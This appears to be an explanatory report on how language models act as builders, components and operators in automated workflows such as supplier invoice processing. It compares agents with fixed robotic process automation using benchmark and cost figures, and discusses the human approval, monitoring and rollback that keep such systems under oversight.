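# How far language models can build and maintain automated workflows, and what human oversight remains

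## What an automated workflow is and what a language model does in it

An automated workflow is a series of steps that moves data or takes actions across software systems when an event triggers it. For example, it might add a record to a database when a customer fills in a form, or email a buyer when a parcel leaves the warehouse. Companies have used automated workflows for decades, and for most of that time people wrote every step by hand. Companies now also use large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text that produce text in response to text. The same model can write code, extract a figure from a scanned document or choose the next step of a task, so companies can use it at different stages of an automation.

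*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026), a study of public workflows on the automation platform n8n, describes the usual parts of a workflow. A trigger starts the run. Action steps do things in other programs, such as sending a message or changing a record, and logic steps branch, merge or reshape the data. AI steps call a model. In one example, the workflow checks a Gmail inbox every 15 minutes, and a model sorts each message into a category such as high priority, inquiry or billing. A second prompt, suited to the category, produces a reply. The workflow then labels the message and saves the reply as a draft, which a person must send.

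### An invoice, from inbox to payment

Paying a supplier is a good example because nearly every company does it and mistakes cost money. The supplier emails an invoice. The workflow picks up the email, extracts the fields (supplier, invoice number, date, quantities, prices, total), finds the corresponding purchase order, compares the two, gets approval and pays.

The standard form of this comparison is three-way matching, in which the price on the invoice must agree with the order and the quantity must agree with the record of what the warehouse received. Microsoft's *Three-way matching policies*, part of the manual for its accounting software, gives an example in which a company orders and receives five machines at 8,000 each, but the supplier bills them at 8,100 each. The company allows a unit price up to 8% above the order and a line total up to 15% above it. The increase of 1.25% is within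 both limits, so the line passes and the company can post the invoice (record it in the accounts).

In the manual's other example, the goods have arrived, but a warehouse worker was interrupted and has not yet entered the receipt. The invoice for two computers therefore fails the quantity check even though it is correct. A company can require somebody to approve an invoice with such a discrepancy before posting it.

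Ordinary code does all of this arithmetic the same way every time, but it makes only the comparisons that somebody wrote into it. The price checks in the example look only at the line for the machines. The invoice therefore passes, even though it charges 4,000 for shipping and the order for the five machines included only 3,000.

### Builder, component, operator

*Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes workflows, in which code fixes the steps in advance, from agents, in which the model chooses the steps as it goes. In everyday business usage, "workflow" means the whole chain of steps, regardless of what chooses them. In this broader sense, a model can have three roles in the invoice workflow: builder, component and operator.

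A language model acting as a builder writes the automation before it runs. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of this in which a person describes the workflow in a structured file and the model writes short functions of 20 to 50 lines that fit into tested templates. The finished code then handles each case without calling the model to decide what to do next. Before the code goes live, it must pass a security scan, a syntax check, a trial run in a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach) and a comparison of its output with known right answers. In a test on 400 small tasks, each of which required turning a request into the correct function call, all the code ran, but in 16 cases it produced wrong values. Only the comparison with known answers caught these, which would otherwise have been silent defects, errors that pass the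 available checks and raise no alarm.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026) includes a task close to the running example, in which the model has to build a screen that flags supplier invoices a person should stop and review. The model isn't given the rule for deciding which invoices to flag, and the sample data contain no examples of several kinds of fault. It therefore has to learn the rule by questioning the stakeholder who wants the screen, which may be harder than writing the code. The benchmark then runs the finished screen on 60 held-out invoices. Catching the invoices that should be flagged accounts for 30% of the score on its own, because missing one is the costly error in this kind of work.

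A model used as a component does one step in a sequence fixed by code. Extracting data from invoices is an obvious candidate, since every supplier lays them out differently and scans are often poor. Trooskens and colleagues tested this on 5,680 invoices. Fixed text patterns got 20.3% of the key fields exactly right, and only 9.2% of the currency amounts. When the code called a model for each extraction (Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025), 80.0% of the key fields were exactly right. The model had also written the surrounding code, so one system can use a model both to write the workflow and to carry out a step in it.

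A newer model would presumably misread fewer fields, but some errors will remain, and their effect depends on what the next step does with a wrong value. Code can check that an amount is a number, but that check doesn't show whether the amount matches the page. Tang and colleagues describe an invoice workflow that writes an incomplete amount into a database after a model step that technically succeeded. Matching catches only some of these errors. Suppose the model swaps two digits and reads the machine line's total of 40,500 as 45,000. That is 12.5% above the order, which is within the 15% tolerance. Finding the error would take a separate check that quantity times price equals the total.

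An operator decides the steps at run time, and a system that works this way is called an agent. In *AGIBenchmark*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents six supplier invoices and tools for reading orders and receipts. The agent had to list every discrepancy, post only the invoices that matched in full and submit a report. In one version of the task, the first posting returned the status "submitted", which didn't show whether it had taken effect. The agent could find out by checking the ledger. If it didn't check, it risked either breaking the task's rules by posting the invoice twice or leaving it unposted.

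Across the twelve tasks of this kind, which also included travel bookings and refunds, fifteen models completed 70 of 180 runs when replies were clear. When the reply was ambiguous, they completed 67 of 180 if the action had gone through and 14 of 180 if it had not. All fifteen were open-weight models, which anyone can download, so these totals don't indicate how well the best commercial systems would perform. The drop from 70 to 14 still shows that many of the runs that succeeded after an ambiguous reply did so because the action happened to have gone through.

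*TRACE* (2026) gives a worked example of a different kind of mistake. An agent handles a $45,000 invoice under a written procedure that requires no procurement review below $50,000. The company has since lowered the limit to $25,000, but nobody updated the procedure. The agent retrieves the supplier's record, which has a flag saying that procurement review is required, and the order shows procurement approval as pending. The agent notes that the supplier is approved and the amounts match, and proceeds. Fixed code containing the old limit would have made the same mistake, but the agent had contrary evidence in its query results, and using such evidence is much of the reason for having an agent in the workflow.

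Commercial products mix these arrangements. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes an agent that watches a mailbox, passes each PDF to a text-recognition service, identifies the supplier, suggests how to book each line and prepares a draft invoice. The agent works through the accounting program's pages much as a clerk would, with a model choosing each step from the labels and messages on the screen. Older robotic process automation follows a fixed script instead. If the agent cannot identify the supplier, it stops and prompts the user. It can create a new supplier record when instructed, but the record stays blocked until a person has reviewed it. The overview says the agent cannot do order matching; Microsoft scheduled that feature for public preview in January 2026 and gave no date for general release.

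### The agent loop

Every agent works by repeating a short cycle, which Bolin (2026) describes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An ordinary program called the harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, some facts about the environment, and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, including the tool's inputs. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the result to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final message.

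For the five machines, the model might first request the invoice, then the order, then the warehouse receipts, and the harness supplies each in turn. With all three in the prompt, the model requests a posting. The harness carries it out and adds the accounting system's reply to the prompt, and the model produces a closing message that the invoice is posted. If a receipt had been missing, the prompt would have been different at that point, and the model's next request should have been different too, although nobody wrote that branch in advance.

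The model never touches the accounts. It produces a request, and the harness acts on it, so the harness is the natural place to control the loop by refusing the request, asking a person or keeping a record. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, puts approval checkpoints there and calls the recorded sequence of inputs, tool calls and results the trace. Anthropic also recommends stopping conditions, such as a maximum number of rounds.

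The model's closing message ends the loop, but it is just more text from the model and does not establish that the work is done. As Zhu and colleagues point out, a booking summary can describe a ticket that was never issued. Similarly, confirming that an invoice was processed requires checking the ledger.

The prompt grows with each round, and a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, so a long run can exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once. Bolin explains that when the conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and continues from there. The shorter version may omit details from early in the run.

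### How a change reaches production

When a model works as a builder, its output normally goes through a process that software teams set up long before language models to catch one another's mistakes. Suppose the outdated procurement limit is in code, and somebody files a request to send invoices above $25,000 to procurement. A programmer or a coding agent finds where the program compares amounts with the limit, edits it and runs the test suite, a set of automatic checks that run the software and compare its behaviour with what it should do. If a test fails, the author goes back to the code. Some failures are regressions, where the change has broken something that used to work, such as the handling of invoices in a foreign currency.

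Once the tests pass, the author opens a pull request, a proposal that shows which lines would change and why. Other people on the team read it, ask for corrections and accept or reject it. If they accept it, the team releases the new version to production, the live system, where faults affect real users and money. If the new version causes problems, the team can return to the last working version, which programmers call a rollback.

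Coding agents now do the early part of this route on their own. In one software task from Zhu and colleagues, a small program leaves a stray quotation mark when a quoted label ends a line. The agent has to find the cause, fix it, run the tests and submit a single change request. The scoring then runs 13 more tests that the agent could not see and checks that it did not change certain protected files, because a change can pass every visible test and still do damage elsewhere.

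Anthropic considers human review crucial even after automated tests, to make sure a solution fits the wider requirements of the system. For example, a test can confirm that an invoice for $30,000 now goes to procurement, but a reviewer has to know or ask whether the new limit should also apply to suppliers with a standing contract.

This route isn't available for the individual decisions of an agent that handles invoices as an operator. The team can test and review the agent's instructions and tools beforehand, but the agent decides whether to post a particular invoice only when that invoice arrives, so any check on the decision has to happen during the run or after it.

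### What oversight means

People can check an automated workflow by approving each action before it happens, watching the work with the power to step in, or inspecting the results afterwards. The Payables Agent offers all three, according to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*. The agent prepares drafts, and a person must approve each one before it becomes an invoice in the books. While it works, users can follow its progress in a side panel and stop a task at any point. Afterwards they can see a timeline of every step.

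Approving each action beforehand lets a person stop harm before it happens, but it takes their time and holds up the work. Watching the work as it runs avoids that delay, but the watcher has to keep up, and Reid and colleagues warn that agents can act faster and in greater volume than reviewers can meaningfully examine. Checking afterwards takes little effort and can cover a sample of cases, but it helps only where someone can still undo the result. For example, a company can correct its own books but cannot take back a payment by itself once the supplier has the money. That is a good reason to require approval before payment, even if every earlier step runs unattended.

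These arrangements count as oversight only if people can notice an error, understand it, and stop or reverse it. Reid and colleagues define oversight in nearly the same way, as keeping agent activity visible enough for the responsible people to interpret it and intervene. The EU's AI Act sets out similar abilities for systems it classes as high-risk, which would not normally include invoice processing. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people in charge must be able to detect anomalies, interpret the output, override or reverse it, and stop the system in a safe state. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it.

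The definition is demanding when applied to the $45,000 invoice. Suppose the workflow had included an approval step, and the approver's screen had read "supplier approved, amount matches order". The approver could have stopped the payment with one click but would have had no reason to. The pending procurement approval was in the order record, and unless the screen displayed it or the approver opened that record, the approval step would have recorded the approver's name without preventing the mistake.

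## Choosing between fixed automation and an agent

Before building an automation, someone has to decide how much of it to fix in advance. A company processing invoices can have a language model write fixed automation, which takes the same path whenever it gets the same input. It can also have an agent handle each invoice, or combine the two.

Fixed automation is repeatable, which makes its mistakes easier to deal with. If the code mishandles credit notes, it mishandles all of them, and a programmer who finds the fault can reproduce it, correct it once and add a test. An auditor can read the rules before the code handles any invoices. An agent's trace of how it handled one invoice doesn't establish how it will handle the next. Fixed code also costs less and runs faster than an agent, which calls a model at every step.

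An agent is useful mainly for handling inputs that nobody planned for. A supplier may send a statement of account where the workflow expects an invoice, or an update may add a confirmation screen to the accounting program. Fixed code can handle these only if somebody wrote a branch for them. An agent can read the document or screen and choose a sensible next step. It needs only written instructions to get started.

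### A comparison in a clinic

*Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) measured some of these differences on a real task in Brazil. A breast specialist had been logging in to a laboratory's web portal, looking up each patient and downloading mammography and ultrasound reports by hand. The researchers built one version with robotic process automation (RPA), in which a fixed script worked through the portal's pages, and another with an agent that chose its actions from the content of each page. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap Google model from 2025.

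Both versions processed the same 69 patients, who had 71 exams that the doctor wanted, and processed them again a week later. For each exam in the portal, the program had to decide whether to download the report. Over the two rounds, RPA got 5 of the 456 decisions wrong and the agent got 16 wrong.

| Both rounds together | RPA | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.90% | 96.49% |
| Wanted reports missed | 0 of 142 | 5 of 142 |
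| Unwanted or duplicate documents downloaded | 5 | 11 |
| Mean time per patient | 16.07 seconds | 207.21 seconds |
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |

The agent took about 13 times as long and cost about six times as much per report. It was also less consistent. In the first round it missed five of the 71 wanted reports, and a week later, with the same patients, it missed none. Anyone who had tested it only in the second week would have concluded that it never missed a report. (Schulz and colleagues also report that both versions collected every expected exam for every registered patient, which is hard to square with the five that the agent missed.)

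RPA's errors were easier to fix than the agent's. The portal displayed reports in frames (separate panes within the page), and the script sometimes selected the wrong frame or read one that was still loading. The team found the cause in the logs and corrected the rule for choosing a frame, and the errors stopped. They could not explain why the agent's results varied between rounds.

The portal's layout did not change during the test, which suits RPA and gave the agent little chance to show the adaptability that people claim for agents. A stronger model might have made fewer mistakes, probably at a higher price per call. Fixed code filtered the exams, checked for duplicates and captured the PDFs, so the test compared fixed automation with a mixed design, not with an agent doing the whole task. The comparison covers the cost of running the two versions but not of building them.

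### When the screen changes

*Are LLM Agents the New RPA?* (Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad, 2025) includes a task in which a program copies employee data from a spreadsheet into a web form whose fields move after every round. UiPath, a commercial RPA product, completed all ten runs. The agent, Anthropic's computer-use tool with the model Claude Sonnet 4, found the right fields, but the application froze after several actions and the researchers abandoned the task after one run.

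RPA succeeded despite its reputation for breaking when a page changes. Older screen-scraping tools replayed exact mouse movements, so a moved field would have broken the automation. Modern RPA works with the logical elements of an interface, such as a field or a button, as *A Nascent Taxonomy of Machine Learning in Intelligent Robotic Process Automation* (2025) explains, and can find a field that has moved, though a renamed field or an extra page could still stop it. The developer also knew beforehand that this form would change and could build the script accordingly.

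On the other two tasks, RPA again succeeded in all ten runs. The agent succeeded in nine of ten runs when it had to watch a share price and six of ten when it had to extract data from four invoices. The invoice task took the agent 203 seconds on average, compared with 20 for RPA. In some invoice runs, the agent opened an office program it didn't need, and those runs usually failed. With so few runs, the difference between six and ten successes is not statistically significant.

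A current agent would probably do better than one from 2025, especially if the application no longer froze. But neither team tested the case that matters most for this choice, an unexpected change to the interface after both versions are in use. RPA needs frequent repairs because of such changes, and agents may well cope with them better.

### Errors over many steps

An agent that gets nearly every step right can still fail often on tasks with many steps. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and failures are independent, a run of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% reliability per step, about 18 in 100 twenty-step runs fail. Cutting the errors per step by a factor of ten, to 99.9% reliability, reduces that to about 2 in 100.

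The formula assumes that steps fail independently, but real failures often share a cause. A badly scanned invoice, for example, can spoil the date, the total and the supplier's name together. With twenty steps at 99% reliability each, 99% of runs would succeed if all the failures fell in the same runs, and 80% would succeed if each step spoiled a different 1% of runs. The true figure must lie between these limits, and the formula's 82% is near the bottom. The formula also assumes that one bad step ruins the run, so an agent that notices and corrects its mistakes will do better.

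*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between accuracy and consistency on questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers used six tries at each question to calculate how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers out of 16. The five models averaged 85.8% on this measure.

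The scores also suggest how far failures depend on one another. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the models, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have got all 16 answers right about 70% of the time. It scored 92.4%, because most of its errors were on a few questions that it kept getting wrong. Between variants of a question, however, failures were close to independent. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, compared with the 77.4% expected if failures on different variants were independent. A team therefore can't find an agent's weak spots by trying one example of each kind of task.

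These percentages don't estimate how reliably an agent would carry out the steps of a workflow, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, and the models answered in a single turn without tools. People got 90.8% right on the original question in each group. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from errors of visual perception, which matters for agents that work from screenshots. Where the software can supply the same information as text, giving the agent the text is probably safer.

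### The break-even point

In the clinic, the agent cost $0.157 more per report than RPA, or $1,570 more over 10,000 reports ($1,870 against $300). At that volume, the agent is cheaper overall if building and repairing the RPA version costs over $1,570 more than setting up and maintaining the agent. For the 71 reports in one round of the test, the gap is only about $11, and almost any repair to the RPA version would cost more than that.

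This calculation leaves out the cost of mistakes. The agent made 11 more errors than RPA over 142 wanted reports, which would be about 775 more over 10,000. If each one cost $2 to find and fix, the cost gap would roughly double. Time may matter too. RPA would finish 10,000 reports in about two days and the agent in about 23 if each handled one patient at a time, although a company could run several copies at once.

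An agent is faster to set up than fixed automation, at least when a person writes the script. Průcha and colleagues needed about 240 minutes to automate the invoice task with RPA and about 15 minutes to write a working prompt for the agent, though about two of the four hours went on learning a text-recognition tool and correcting a formatting error. Each agent run cost about $0.28. For a monthly job, replacing the agent would save less than $4 a year, which would never justify half a day of a developer's time. However, a language model can reduce that time by writing the script, and so make fixed automation worthwhile at lower volumes.

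Falling model prices strengthen the case for agents over fixed automation. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

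A fall of that size could nearly close the cost gap between the agent and RPA at the clinic. Schulz and colleagues give only a total cost for the agent. If $0.030 per report went on computing infrastructure, as with RPA, and the other $0.157 on model calls, a 13-fold fall would bring the cost of model calls down to about $0.012. The repair budget over 10,000 reports would then drop from $1,570 to about $120, which could be less than the cost of fixing a single broken script.

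A company may not see savings on this scale. Roodman and Bye find that the decline slows from 75-fold a year when models first reach a given level of performance to 4.7-fold a year two years later. The rate also varies with the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 24.5-fold and 3.23-fold a year for two mathematics benchmarks.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) of the Oxford Internet Institute compared list prices across the whole range of models on sale and found that the price per token (the fragments of text that providers charge for) fell about 40% a year after adjusting for quality. The data did not establish any decline in the price per completed task, but they covered too few of the cheapest models to test Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI also measures something different, because it tracks whichever model reaches a fixed score most cheaply. To get the kind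 of saving Epoch AI measures, a company has to keep switching to cheaper models and retesting its agent each time.

Making a model's answers more consistent can also reduce the saving. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 63.1% on the 16-answer measure at its low reasoning setting and 80.5% at its high one, but its average reasoning per question rose from 29 tokens to 6,616.

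### Mixed designs

A company can choose between fixed automation and an agent for each step, or use an agent to work out a procedure and then turn that procedure into fixed automation. *Get Experience from Practice* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of the second approach called record and replay. A person or a capable model completes the task once while the system records the actions. The system then summarises the recording as both an exact sequence of clicks or software calls and a more general description of the procedure.

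When the task comes up again, the system replays the exact sequence if the circumstances closely match the original. If they have changed, a model works out new actions from the general description. Check functions test whether it is safe to continue. In the invoice workflow, a check might confirm that the right supplier's page is open before the system enters an amount.

An expensive model can make the recording and a cheap one can replay it, so most runs need little computing. The hard part is choosing how much detail to keep. A recording of every click may fail after a small change to the page, while a very general description leaves a weak model to fill in details it may get wrong. Feng and colleagues leave open how to ensure a recording contains everything a later run will need, and how to keep the replay working when something unexpected happens.

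Later systems balance fixed automation and agents differently. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes an agent that uses a recorded demonstration as a guide. The agent receives a summary of the subtasks and their goals but no screen coordinates, so it has to find the buttons on the live screen itself. *AppAgent-Claw* (2026) stays closer to a script. It turns a user's demonstration into a reusable workflow with checks, a controlled fallback, and several ways of locating each target. In *AutoRPA* (2026), a model writes automation code from an agent's interactions with the screen, and the result is similar to ordinary RPA.

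Another option is to run fixed automation on every case and call an agent only for exceptions. Code could match and post ordinary invoices, and an agent could investigate those that fail, for example by checking whether a missing warehouse receipt is just late. At the clinic's prices, if the script ran on 10,000 reports and 500 of them then needed the agent, the total would be about $394, compared with $1,870 for using the agent on all 10,000.

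This arrangement depends on the code detecting its own failures. The clinic's RPA script already had a simpler fallback. It had four methods of extracting a PDF and moved to the next only if one failed. When the script picked the wrong frame, it apparently still got a document, so it did not try another method. An agent assigned to handle exceptions would not have received those cases either.

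## Building a program or workflow from a description

A language model can now do most of the work of building fixed automation, an agent or a mixture of the two from a written description. It produces either program code or a file that a workflow platform can load.

### From request to working code

Suppose the request is "Compare each invoice with its purchase order and send me the ones that don't match." A coding agent, which reads, writes and runs code in a software project, first searches the project for code that already connects to the accounting system, the field names in an order record, and any notes the team keeps about how it writes software. It then plans the parts (fetch the order, compare prices, compare quantities, send the list) and writes code for each.

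Next, the agent runs the code on a sample invoice. Perhaps the run fails because the invoice gives the order number as "PO-1187" and the accounting system stores it as 1187. The harness adds the error message to the prompt, the model changes the code to drop the prefix, and the agent runs it again. The agent repeats this process until the code handles the sample correctly and passes the test suite.

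This cycle can only correct mistakes that show up as errors or failed tests. The request doesn't define what counts as a match, so the agent has to ask, find a rule in the existing code or guess. If it guesses that a price may be up to 8% above the order, but the company allows no difference, the program will run without errors and the agent will have no reason to change it.

### How long a task models can finish

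The best-known measure of how much software work a model can do alone comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of the successful attempts. It then gives each task to an agent six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.

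The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts an 80% chance. Both differ from the time the agent itself takes, which is usually several times shorter.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) notes that METR's 50% horizon for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was 2 hours 17 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes. The curve gives the probability of success as *P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ), where *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two horizons give a β of about 0.8. On the same curve, its 95% horizon would be under four minutes and its 99% horizon about half a minute.

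Those last two numbers are extrapolations. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks. The curve may also have the wrong shape. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder than 2-minute ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

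Horizons have grown quickly since GPT-5. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists 50% horizons of about 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2, about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. When METR added the Mythos model in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

Later models are too capable for the tasks to measure fully. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability. Mythos 5 still sometimes misread nuanced instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on a more open-ended research task. In November, METR (2026) rated the model's successor, Mythos 5.2, substantially more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with a verifiable result.

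Later that month, METR published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that required judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

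A long time horizon on METR's software tasks does not mean that a model can do a day of someone's job. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and success criteria that a program can check. The human completion times also come from people who were new to each task. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer; someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

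Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. Their success depends heavily on the type of work. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared OpenAI's internal figures with an extrapolation of METR's. Benchmark scores implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. That was 133 times OpenAI's own estimate for its internal work, which works out to about 12 minutes. The corresponding figure for Google was about 9 minutes.

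The size of the gap is uncertain, because 26.7 hours is well beyond what METR's tasks could measure in May. When Naam used benchmark scores for the same models that the companies had measured, the ratios fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, which are still large. OpenAI's agents finish nearly half of tasks that take a person several hours, but they succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 12 minutes. The time a person needs therefore seems to be a weak predictor of whether an agent will succeed at this kind of work.

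### Drawing a workflow from a request

Many business automations are diagrams on a platform such as n8n or Dify, in which each box is a step and the arrows show how data passes between steps. *Chat2Workflow* (Zhong, Wang et al., 2026) tested whether models can build these diagrams from written requests. It turned real workflows into 27 tasks, each with two to four successive instructions. The first instruction is to build a workflow, and the later ones are to add, change or remove something. Each of the 79 instructions has three test cases, for a total of 237.

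For each instruction, the model lists the types of steps it will use, explains its design and writes the workflow in a simplified notation. A converter turns the workflow into a file that Dify can load. The pass rate is the share of instructions for which the file loads, has the right inputs and outputs, and is logically consistent. The resolve rate is the share of test cases in which the workflow runs and its output meets every requirement.

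| Model | Valid workflows (pass rate) | Correct results (resolve rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 80.17% | 60.20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.31% | 47.96% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.51% | 47.40% |
| GLM-4.7 (best open-weight model) | 69.20% | 46.55% |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.26% | 34.46% |

These models all date from late 2025, and current ones would very likely do better. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 about a month after GPT-5.1, and its resolve rate is 13 points higher. The gap between the two columns may well remain even as scores improve, since a file can load and run and still do the wrong thing.

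The instructions were clearer than most real requests. They named the input and output variables, and volunteers checked that each was unambiguous enough for a person to rebuild the workflow from it. The models also had only 20 kinds of step to choose from, while Dify offers hundreds of extensions. So the scores mostly reflect how well models turn a clear request into a working diagram, and would probably be lower for vague requests.

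Zhong and colleagues sort the errors into four groups: format, graph, semantics and consistency. A format error breaks the rules of the notation. If the model leaves out a closing bracket in the invoice workflow, or mishandles a quotation mark in a supplier's name, the platform cannot load the file. Such errors are impossible to miss and usually easy to fix.

Graph errors are faults in how the steps connect. The model might put the price comparison before the step that fetches the purchase order it needs. It might also add a step that checks warehouse receipts but draw no arrow to it, and if the platform accepts the file, invoices go through without that check. An invoice with several lines needs a loop that repeats the comparison for each line, and the model can connect that loop incorrectly. In one of the benchmark's tasks, the model Kimi K2 Instruct drew a forbidden arrow from a loop to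 its own starting point, which stopped the workflow from running.

In a semantic error, the model uses a step in a way that doesn't match what the step does or what input it accepts. It might send the text of the supplier's email to a step that takes a PDF, or pass the whole list of invoice lines to a step that takes one amount. Some of these errors stop the run, while others produce a wrong answer, for example when a step compares amounts as text and so puts 9,000 above 10,000.

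A consistency error is a mismatch between the workflow and the request, or between parts of the model's own answer. For example, a user might ask for a list of invoices that don't match and get the ones that do. Or the user might then ask for currency conversion, and the model adds it but drops the receipt check from the first version. Every step and connection in the workflow may still be valid, so somebody has to compare the results with what the user wanted to notice the problem.

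Most models' results worsened as the requirements changed, most steeply after the first change. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a model that has captured the core logic by that point handles further small changes better.

Letting the model repair its work helped a little. In a second experiment, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 worked as agents with written guidelines, a summary of the variables from earlier rounds and up to five attempts at each workflow. Automatic repairs dealt with four common faults, including broken notation and steps in the wrong order. The resolve rate rose by 4.78 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 6.05 for GPT-5.2. The gains may have been small because the repairs dealt with faults visible in the file, while many of the remaining failures would show up only in the results.

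### A large rewrite

Models have done far larger jobs than these diagrams when they had an existing program to copy. Bun is a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its developers wrote it in Zig, a language that requires programmers to manage memory by hand, and memory mistakes kept causing crashes and leaks. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes before the program runs.

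*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated all 535,496 lines of Bun's Zig code into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Jarred Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The rewrite used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The account therefore comes from an interested party, but outsiders can inspect the result because Bun's code is public.

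To prepare, Sumner spent about three hours working with Claude to decide how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote up their decisions as a porting guide. Other agents worked out when the program should release the memory behind each data field. Sumner then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. One agent translated each file, two checked the translation for differences from the original and breaches of the guide, and a fourth corrected the problems they found.

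At the peak, about 64 agents ran this process at once and wrote 1,300 lines a minute. None of the code worked at first. The compiler found about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves and fixed. They then worked through the failing tests. Within two days of the first full run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

Sumner watched the agents for most of the 11 days, looking for problems in their output. When something went wrong, Sumner usually changed the agents' instructions rather than the code. For example, when agents sharing a copy of the project began to interfere with one another's unsaved changes, Sumner added an instruction banning the commands that caused the problem.

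Once every test passed on all six versions of the supported operating systems, Sumner checked that the tests were really running, tried some commands by hand and accepted the code into the main project. Sumner also read much of the new code alongside the old. The 11 days do not include preparing a release, and in July the Rust version was still available only as a preview.

The Bun team estimates that the work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices and would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year. The team later found and fixed 19 regressions that the tests had missed, mostly where code that looks the same in both languages behaves differently.

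The Bun team reports that the new version was otherwise an improvement. It fixes 128 bugs present in the last Zig release and ran 2% to 5% faster in the team's benchmarks. When the team built the same project 2,000 times in a row, the new version's memory use levelled off at about 609 MB, while the old version's climbed to 6,745 MB. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run on the Rust version since a release on 17 June and starts 10% faster on Linux.

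A rewrite is easier to check than a new system because the old program shows what the new one should do. If an agent isn't sure how Bun should handle an odd file name, it can read the Zig code or run it. Bun's developers had written their tests in TypeScript, separately from the Zig code, so the same tests worked on the Rust version. The tests make almost 1.4 million individual checks on Linux. A failing test gave the agents a specific fault to fix, so they could keep working without asking Sumner about each one.

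A company could check a rewrite of its invoice workflow in much the same way. It could run the old and new versions on last year's invoices, with payments disabled, and look at every case where their results differed. A new workflow has no old version to compare with, so someone has to work out the right decisions first.

Matching the old program doesn't make the new one correct, though. The agents copied at least one error from Bun's Zig code, where the program could access one position past the end of a list. Similarly, a faithful rewrite of an invoice workflow would keep any outdated approval limit.

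### Real work at Epoch AI

Models did much worse when Epoch AI tested them on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models by the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The tasks included designing graphics and planning research projects, and the models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that this first round, in October, covered six models and 11 tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the best average score, 65%.

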